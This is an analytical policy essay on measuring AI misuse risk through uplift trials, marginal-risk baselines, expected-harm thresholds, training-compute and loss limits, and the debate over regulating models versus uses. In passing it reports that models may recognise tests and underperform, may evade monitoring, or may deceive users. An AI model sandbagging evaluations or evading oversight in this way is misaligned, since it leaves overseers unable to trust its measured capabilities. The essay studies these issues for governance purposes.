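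The models working alone often beat the people using them. On a molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49%, while people with AI scored 25%. An uplift trial can therefore greatly underestimate a system's capability, because participants ask poor questions or reject correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, people with AI did better, scoring 28% compared with 21% for the best model alone.

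This trial was less rigorous than the laboratory one. Ten of its 57 participants did most of the question sets, and they alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order instead of a random one. Even so, poor design probably doesn't explain all of the difference from the laboratory results. Answering a question about growing cells takes a different skill from keeping cells alive, and the computer tasks were much closer to what language models do best.

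### Developers' own trials

Gupta and colleagues had three groups of participants. The first planned an attack with a search engine on one day and revised the plan with the model the next. The second used only the search engine, and the third took part only in the model condition. Specialists graded each plan without knowing which tools its author had used. Because the control groups had the search engine instead of the model, the trial is closer to comparing the model with search than to the formula above, which adds the model to search.

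The researchers decided in advance to call uplift "material" only if the model improved some measure by at least 10% of its range, the improvement was statistically significant, and both held for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological plans showed the least uplift, even though graders rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones. Expert-quality explanations evidently do not guarantee better plans than people can make with a search engine.

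The control group did not come back for a second day, so any improvement in the revised plans might come from the extra day of work rather than from the model. Requiring uplift in new plans as well reduces the risk of a false alarm. After the trial, Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filter, and in a repeat test the radiological result no longer exceeded the threshold.

Anthropic has run trials with novices and with experts. The expert trials matter because a novice may fail for reasons that would not stop a trained biologist. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts' scores for written protocols were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set its warning level at 2. It then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The groups were small and Anthropic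 gave no confidence intervals, so the rise towards 2 and the later dip may both be noise. Anterola and colleagues add that a model may have recognised that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

Two studies from January 2024 are still widely cited but are too old to be much evidence about a 2026 model, especially one with good tools. RAND, a US research institute, assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy over internet access alone.

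### Comparing a system with older or open-weight models

A developer can also compare its system with other AI. Suppose the system in the invented trial still brings people to 25%, and the researchers run several control groups:

| What the control group has | Success rate | Uplift from the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Internet without any AI | 10% | 15 points |
| Internet and last year's model | 18% | 7 points |
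| Internet with AI-written search answers | 20% | 5 points |
| Internet and the best open-weight model | 22% | 3 points |

All four figures are correct, and a developer could quote any of them. The 15-point figure measures how much AI has changed what a beginner can do, and the 3-point figure measures what this release adds for someone who can already download a good model.

Comparing a new model with an older one is often the cheapest method, because evaluators can run both through the same automated tests without recruiting anyone. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this as a common way to show that a new model is safe. If the new model scores consistently below one that a developer has already judged safe to release, it needs less testing. This reasoning holds only if the earlier judgement is still right. A model that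 was safe as a chatbot in 2025 may not be safe with a 2026 scaffold, in which case a weaker model may not be safe either. The report also advises testing new kinds of ability separately, such as using a computer, even when a model's general scores are low.

A comparison against an open-weight model should likewise use the model as attackers would run it, with its safeguards removed and good tools attached. If the control group has the open-weight model in a bare chat window and the AI group has a well-built agent, part of the 3 points comes from the scaffold.

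### Marginal risk

Uplift measures how much more often people succeed. Whether that makes the world more dangerous also depends on who would try, what defences exist and how easily defenders can respond. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models, which is the risk they add compared with existing technology, closed models or another reference point.

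To assess the risk that attackers will use an open-weight model to find software flaws, an analyst first specifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open-weight models (attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws) and the existing defences (companies run the same tools and pay outsiders to report flaws). The analyst looks for evidence of extra risk from the model only after these steps. Finally, the analyst asks how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same model, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

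Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues concluded in early 2024 that the marginal risk in this case was low, but models have improved so much since then that this conclusion needs reassessing. By contrast, they found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned open models made these much easier to produce than ordinary image-editing software did. They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They acknowledge that the framework leaves out the benefits of releasing a model and the risks that nobody has thought of yet.

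In the case of companies A, B, C and D, the framework counts C's scanner as part of the baseline because it existed before A's model. Whatever the model makes possible with the scanner is therefore the model's marginal risk. If the model had come first, the framework would have attributed the joint capability to the scanner, because it always attributes joint capability to the newest part. This makes sense for deciding whether to release that part, but it is no more neutral than the other ways of dividing credit. California's law on frontier AI includes a comparison of this kind by excluding information that is already publicly accessible.

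### Small increments and a rising total

Suppose beginners succeed 10% of the time without AI, and regulators consider an uplift of more than 5 percentage points unacceptable. One company releases a model that raises the success rate to 13%. The next company uses 13% as its baseline and raises the rate to 16%. Three later releases, measured the same way, raise it to 19%, 22% and 25%. Each release passes because it adds only 3 points, but the five together add 15, three times the limit.

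*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether their baseline is a world without modern AI or one that includes the riskiest models already available. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers themselves, calls the gradual rise "risk creep".

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that six companies' frameworks (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. As of October 2025, some of these provisions allowed a company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor had released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

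The developers argue in their defence that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can use another. OpenAI added that it would relax its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it would stay more protective than the competitor. The argument has some force for a single company deciding about a single model.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* responds with an analogy. A careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic is not excused by learning that another laboratory is just as careless. But the analogy doesn't fit every case. The second laboratory nearly doubles the monthly risk, to 1.99%, because either could have an accident. A second, equally capable model need not double the risk of a deliberate attack, because an attacker who can already use one model gains little from the other.

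The developers' defence therefore depends on models being close substitutes, and often they are not. Williams and colleagues point out that an attacker can combine two models with different strengths to do what neither could do alone. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, so they are more like the laboratory accidents. And a company rarely knows enough about a competitor's model to be sure it is equally capable or its safeguards are weaker, since developers struggle to establish this even for their own models.

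Measuring every release against a world without AI would expose the rising total, but the Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It would also assign all 15 points to the fifth company in the example, although withdrawing its model would remove only 3. Reporting both figures is sensible. A company can see from the increment what its own release changes, and a government can use the total to judge whether the companies together have gone too far. But no company is responsible for the total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state their baseline, be more open about risk factors and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

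### Thresholds based on expected harm

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common way for companies to set thresholds, using the expected harm above a baseline without AI. For each type of attack,

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, added up over all types of attack.

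Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success causes $100,000 in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 25%, the expected harm rises to $25 million, an increase of $15 million. If AI also doubles the number of attempts by making attacks easier, the expected harm rises to $50 million, an increase of $40 million. An uplift trial measures only the change in the success rate, so it would miss most of this increase.

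Anterola and colleagues also account for how a company releases its model by multiplying the harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if anyone can pay to use the model online, lower if only approved customers can, and possibly higher than 1 if the weights are public. This is a compromise between attributing danger to the model and attributing it to the system, because the same weights can fall above or below a threshold depending on who has access and what safeguards apply.

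The cyberattack calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On that basis, public access to a model as capable as Mythos could add about $68 billion a year. To keep the increase below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. These numbers are illustrative, since most of the inputs are the paper's own assumptions, including that AI gives defenders no help. About 73% of the extra harm comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing, where defenders' AI may be most useful. Large changes in the inputs don't alter the conclusion that the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion a year, but they do alter the figure for restricted access.

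The proposed minimum threshold for cyberattacks is much simpler. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero, using a fixed scaffold and budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that models process). Before 2026, no model had done so. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 6 of 10.

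The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to stop one lucky run from triggering it. But with the standard method that the paper names, a single success in any number of attempts is enough to put the lower end above zero. According to the paper, the threshold would stand even if the harm estimates changed. It is therefore a capability test for a model in a standard system, and the expected-harm calculation explains why the test matters but doesn't determine where the threshold is set.

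A baseline without AI prevents the total from rising unnoticed, but it does not divide that total among companies. If two developers released equally capable models, each would calculate the same $68 billion, although the second release might add much less than the first.

For biology, Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible minimum. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to check an estimate against, whereas cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and losses. The researchers divide an attack into stages, from planning to delivery, and multiply the chances of completing each stage. Suppose three stages have chances of 50%, 10% and 10%, for an overall chance of 0.5%. If AI makes the first stage certain, the overall chance doubles to only 1%, and further help with that stage adds nothing.

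Language models currently help most with information, while hands-on skill and access to materials remain the main obstacles. Anterola and colleagues would therefore consider a biological threshold crossed only when AI substantially raises the chance of completing those harder stages, perhaps doubling the overall chance of success. They treat the obstacles as temporary because biological design programs, laboratory robots and automated DNA synthesis are already reducing them. No one has yet estimated how much these technologies have reduced the obstacles at each stage.

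## Training-compute thresholds and the capability they leave out

Uplift trials and simulated attacks need a finished model, and they are slow and expensive. Lawmakers in the EU and California have therefore tied extra duties to training compute, which a developer can work out before training begins. The compute figure stays the same whatever anyone later builds around the model.

### Counting the operations

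For the networks behind language models, a standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. To predict one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

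A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer would reach it by training the same network on about 24 trillion tokens.

Developers can also estimate the total from their hardware. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The example model would take at least 33,000 chip-weeks at that speed, and more in practice because chips rarely reach it. A 2025 report for the European Commission's research centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommends that developers submit both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean.

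Suppose company B connects the finished model to a network scanner and writes a scaffold that lets the model run commands. N and D don't change, so the model's training compute is still 6.3 × 10^24. B has trained nothing, so its own training compute is zero.

Running the model for longer doesn't change its training compute either, because the operations it performs then are not part of training. Each token takes about 2 × N operations, or 1.4 × 10^11, so a task of 1,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10^14 and one a thousand times longer takes 1.4 × 10^17. Even if these operations counted, it would take 45 million of the longer tasks to equal the training compute.

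The total does rise if someone trains the model further, for instance on examples of successful tool use. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is roughly 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. An extra 1% would take the example model to 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

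### What the EU and California lines include

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory text, the total covers activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation (using models to write training material) and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, also fits this description.

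California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition does not mention synthetic data. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

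Neither law's total includes the operations a finished model performs for its users, or anything its tools do.

Researchers disagree about what the total should include. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and that repeating the calculation for every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. The 1% figure is now too low for some models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 20% of its compute after pretraining. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model did the same, the total would double to 1.26 × 10^25. That would put the model above the EU's threshold, but it would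 remain below if only pretraining counted.

The count also has a gap for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI points out that policies typically count only the student's training, even though much of what the student learns depends on the computing power that went into the teacher. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and generating synthetic data took about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining budget. Recital 111 would count that quarter. Erben and colleagues' proposed framework would leave out standard datasets that a developer could reuse for other models.

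### Four reasons the number can mislead

Two systems built on models with the same training compute can have very different capabilities. Better algorithms, reinforcement learning, longer running time and tools can each cause the difference, and many published comparisons change more than one of these at once.

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less training compute, so models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year. On a test of school mathematics, a model once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Erben and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68%, with about 2% more training compute.

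Reinforcement learning adds to total training compute, but often by much less than its effect on capability would suggest. During this stage, DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition, using about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pretraining. Epoch AI argues that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining at that scale would have achieved very little. But Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 after pretraining, without a significant improvement in performance. No fixed ratio would therefore convert reinforcement learning operations into equivalent pretraining operations.

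Computing power used at run time doesn't count toward the training-compute total. Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in run-time compute can improve performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. With that increase, the example model would perform like one trained with between 1.9 × 10^25 and 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model runs for longer. At the rate Ord cites, making up that hundredfold difference would take between 100 and about 15,000 times as much run-time compute, and much of that range is beyond the point where gains tend to level off.

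Adding tools to a model also leaves its training-compute total unchanged. The clearest evidence that tools add capability comes from comparisons that keep the model fixed. In the Incalmo experiment, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 broke into 37 of 40 simulated networks with added tools and 3 without them. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI attributes that gain to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so it is not evidence about tools. Epoch AI offers Claude Code as an example of capability gained through design, but part of that gain comes from training the model to use the tools, which counts towards the total.

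### Claude models below California's line

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that many used far less compute, and that outsiders often overestimate the amount. Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms, so the disclosure is not evidence that tools have replaced training.

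Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The law requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, which would not apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026. It could still apply to Anthropic's larger models, some of which may exceed the threshold. A developer with even one model above the threshold is a "frontier developer."

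The compute that legally counts toward a model's total may also be larger than the figure for its main training run. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning, each stage would be below California's threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would be above it.

Kaplan also predicts, according to 凤凰网, that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. If so, a company could make some of the world's most capable models and never meet California's definition. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total computing power may therefore remain informative even if the amount used to train one model is not.

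The EU's threshold is ten times lower than California's, so a model that falls outside California's definition may still exceed the EU's threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

Two weeks before Kaplan's disclosure, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by a different measure, their pretraining loss (Pachocki, 2026). This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 2 in this case. Lower values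 of both are better.

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Kaplan describes a proposal in which developers would each adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

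The main advantage of measuring loss instead of training compute is that loss falls when algorithms improve, even if the number of operations doesn't rise. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which gives an earlier warning than tests of the finished model.

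Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own losses and pairing each company's figures with capability scores. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. 凤凰网 gives these pairs:

| | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
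| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company uses its own data and units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on capability. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed, but the score rose by 22 points. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. However, o1 and o3 also reason at length before they answer, so some of the increase comes from computing power used at run time. The figures do not separate this effect from that of reinforcement learning.

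Kaplan's figures for 2026 support Pachocki's proposal better. Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9. Fable 5.2 had 0.237 and 179.4, and an unreleased model from November had 0.225 and 186.3. Of the seven Claude models from Fable 5 onwards for which 凤凰网 gives both numbers, only one, an internal model from August, scored lower than a model with a higher loss. Loss seems to have predicted scores fairly well while Anthropic was improving its pretraining quickly, but poorly in 2024 and early 2025, when most of the improvement came from later stages of training.

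Comparing developers by loss would be difficult even with a shared dataset. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Kaplan adds that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how it ends pretraining. The developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for a low loss.

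Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, four recent models improved steadily with size, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan accepts, because the largest model also seemed aware most often that it was being tested.

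These arguments are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal included other measurements, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Neither loss nor training compute changes when someone connects a finished model to a tool.

### The defence of thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They would use compute thresholds only to decide which models to evaluate further. Evaluators would then test those models with fine-tuning and other enhancements, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer needs.

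Compute suits that first step because it is easy to calculate and, for a given set of algorithms, hard to reduce without losing capability. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. It also spares small companies, since Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. The best argument for compute may be that regulators can use it before training starts, when there is no model to test and nobody knows which tools people will connect to it. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could notify regulators three to four weeks ahead.

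It is worse for a filter to miss a dangerous model than to select a harmless one. Selecting a harmless model wastes the developer's money on tests, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may never be tested more closely.

Gains from tools do little to weaken a training-compute threshold as a filter if they go mostly to models already above it. There is some evidence for this pattern. In the exploit tests described earlier, Mythos built about ten times as many exploits as Opus 4.6 with the same scaffold. A regulator looking for the most dangerous systems would do well to start with the most capable models, and training compute is a rough guide to which models those are.

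The filter works less well if regulators are concerned with a fixed level of danger. In the invented example of the two models, the scaffold helped the strong model more, but it also raised the weak one from 2% to 30%. With Incalmo, even the small Claude Haiku 3.5 broke into most of the simulated networks. If regulators set the threshold where models become dangerous without tools, they would miss weaker models that are dangerous with them.

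Regulators could allow for this by setting the threshold lower. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pretraining can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and suggest accounting for these when setting the threshold. Suppose models without enhancements become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP. With a margin of 20, the threshold would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the 70-billion-parameter model would be above it. But no margin is large enough for a task that a model cannot attempt without a tool, because the compute-equivalent gain is then undefined.

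The defence therefore supports using a training-compute threshold to choose which models to test first, but not to treat models below it as safe. The threshold also misses company B, which has never trained a model but whose agent may be dangerous.

### Proposed repairs

Each of the main proposals deals with some of the four problems:

| | Lower compute line | Capability test | Controls at run time |
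|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Yes, if regulators keep lowering it | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Partly | Yes | No |
| More running time | Only through a margin | If the test budget is large enough | Yes, on hosted services |
| Tools | Only through a margin | If the test includes them | If the service can see their use |

Lowering the threshold is the simplest change, but in 2025 Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise it from 10^25 to 10^26, because the existing threshold would cover too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Kaplan's disclosure undermines that recommendation, since a threshold of 10^26 would have left out most of the Claude models released in 2026.

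Erben and colleagues also suggest a moving threshold, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly what Ord's figures imply for Grok 4, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This would keep the number of models covered manageable, but the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, even if better algorithms were making smaller runs more dangerous. To track a fixed level of capability, the threshold would have to fall. If the compute needed for that level dropped threefold each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need to be about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. The law would then cover more small companies, unless it also set a minimum revenue, as California's does for its strictest duties.

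A capability trigger would apply duties to a model based on what it can do in tests. Kaplan favours a score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. He argues that developers would find a capability score harder to manipulate than loss, because to lower it they would have to sell a worse product or lie. This is persuasive for general ability, which customers pay for, but less so for dangerous abilities, because a developer loses no sales by using a poor scaffold when it tests its model's knowledge of pathogens.

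Capability tests come too late to influence how a developer trains the model. Erben and colleagues propose investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, as a way to catch false reports. This addition would take little effort and would also identify honest developers whose methods had become much more efficient.

Run-time controls include monitoring how customers use a model, checking who they are and limiting what an agent can do. Ansari reviewed 20 such mechanisms and found that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove controls built into a model, but not those on the surrounding platform.

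A simple threshold on running compute would not work well. The simulated company attack that Anterola and colleagues chose as a trigger has a budget of 100 million tokens. Processing that many tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^19 operations, or roughly half a day on a single A100 at full rated speed. A larger model would need more, but many legitimate coding agents would use as much. An attacker could also divide the work among several accounts. A provider would have to look at what the agent was doing, which raises privacy problems. It would see nothing if the attacker ran an open-weight model on private hardware.

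## Arguments for regulating models, systems, uses or companies

Capability tests and run-time controls are both proposed repairs to compute thresholds, but they place duties on different companies because the tests apply to a model and the controls to the service that hosts it. Lawmakers could also regulate particular uses of AI, or any company that spends enough on developing it. Each option has serious defenders, who often worry about different dangers.

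### Whether safety is a property of the model

The best-known argument against concentrating on models is *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in March 2024. The essay, which is mainly about misuse, argues that whether an output does harm usually depends on what someone does with it, and that a model has no way to determine this because a person who wants to misuse it can leave out the incriminating details. If both premises are right, no safety training can make a model refuse all harmful requests and only those, and most defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

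A phishing email may tell an employee only that a project is due and ask them to click on a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. To avoid writing such emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Propagandists can likewise ask a model for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context themselves. In biology, most questions a would-be attacker would ask are ordinary questions about laboratory work.

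Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend defences at the places where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. An analyst who reviews hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence than a model judging a single request. They want outsiders to lead the testing, because a developer is reluctant to build a powerful hacking system around its own model and risk discovering a danger it cannot fix.

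Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. In his view, other measures belong in the system or in the setting where people use it, and finding the best place for each takes careful judgement. He accepts a number of their points but thinks blanket statements that rule out intervening on either the model or the system are unhelpful.

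The disagreement is narrower than the essay's title suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally made another exception for sexual images of adults who had not consented, but dropped it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. In a correction, they add that many developers reasonably make their models refuse to generate any nude images, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

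That correction supports much of O'Keefe's argument. A model does not have to know a user's purpose if refusing everyone would block little legitimate work, and a developer can consider how much it would block for each danger. The argument about missing context also applies only to measures that rely on the model's judgement. A developer can filter hazardous biology out of the training data, guard the weights against theft or delay a release without the model having to guess anyone's intentions.

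### Why safety and capability are different questions

The essay argues that the safety of a model depends on who uses it, for what purpose and against what defences. This doesn't show that dangerous capability belongs to the whole system, which is a separate claim that what a model can do depends on its scaffold and tools.

Safety can depend on context even when capability does not. A model can write a persuasive email without any tools, so that capability is in its weights. Whether the email is harmful depends on whether a marketing department or a thief sends it. Mythos built far more exploits than Opus 4.6 did in the same scaffold, so most of that difference came from the model, but whether an exploit does damage depends on whether it goes to the software's maker or to a criminal.

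A regulator could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about safety and still have good reason to ask which model a system uses. They themselves recommend that testers give early warning of what attackers could do with the most advanced models, which would be pointless if all models were equally capable.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two traditions behind the confusion over whether to attribute a dangerous capability to the model or the whole system. Safety engineers usually assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Frontier model researchers usually look for problems that are not tied to one application, such as an ability to evade human control. Their research can identify an ability that every product built on the model might inherit, but it cannot establish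 that a particular product is safe.

### Regulating uses

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, concludes that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. In TIME in 2024, he compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argues that the benefits and harms of a general-purpose technology arise almost entirely in its applications, and that its maker cannot control what those will be. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to his readers, he adds that if motor manufacturers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, which would mean fewer guided bombs but also fewer dialysis machines.

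In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng extended the comparison to training compute, which he likened to a motor's horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run a dangerous medical device or equipment in a bioweapons laboratory, so he argued that horsepower is a poor measure of risk. He would set stricter rules for riskier applications and for those that reach more people. A company whose chatbot has 100 million users would have to be more transparent than a research project with 100 users.

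Gary Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, replied that explosives also have good and bad uses, yet the law regulates how companies make them, who they sell to and what they report. Having many good uses therefore does not settle whether a technology should be regulated at the source.

The better comparison depends on how much of the harmful work the product does. Someone who builds a guided bomb around an electric motor still has to supply the explosive, the guidance and the expertise. A model that turns a known flaw into a working exploit does the part of the attack that used to need an expert. Ng made his comparison before models could do this reliably, but it still fits many everyday risks, such as bad medical advice. It may also fit laboratory work, where Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from AI.

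Rules on uses also do little to stop people who already intend to commit a crime. Breaking into a hospital's network is illegal with or without AI. Ng answers that when flaws become easier to find, defenders have the advantage because they can fix them. He concedes that a state with advanced AI might attack a regional bank without comparable AI, and wants governments to invest in defences for such cases.

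Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules on uses can be more burdensome than rules on models, because they cover far more people. They cite a Texas bill so broad that a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, since the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the ad. They also argue that rules on uses are a poor way to deal with a model that deceives or blackmails its users, who would have little chance of detecting the problem in advance.

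A narrower bill would avoid the trouble with job advertisements, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on uses may be justified. Their point about hidden flaws is harder to answer, because a customer cannot correct what a developer has trained into the weights. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 paper on British policy, recommends rules for frontier systems to complement the rules on uses.

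### Controlling models at the source

The argument for regulating models is that a rule applied before release can affect every later use while placing duties on only a few companies. Few companies can train the most capable models, though many can build products on them. Applying the rule before release matters because nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights.

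LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that the characteristics of advanced models create distinctive problems across industries, whoever makes or uses the models. If so, separate regulators for medicine and banking would each deal with only part of the same problem.

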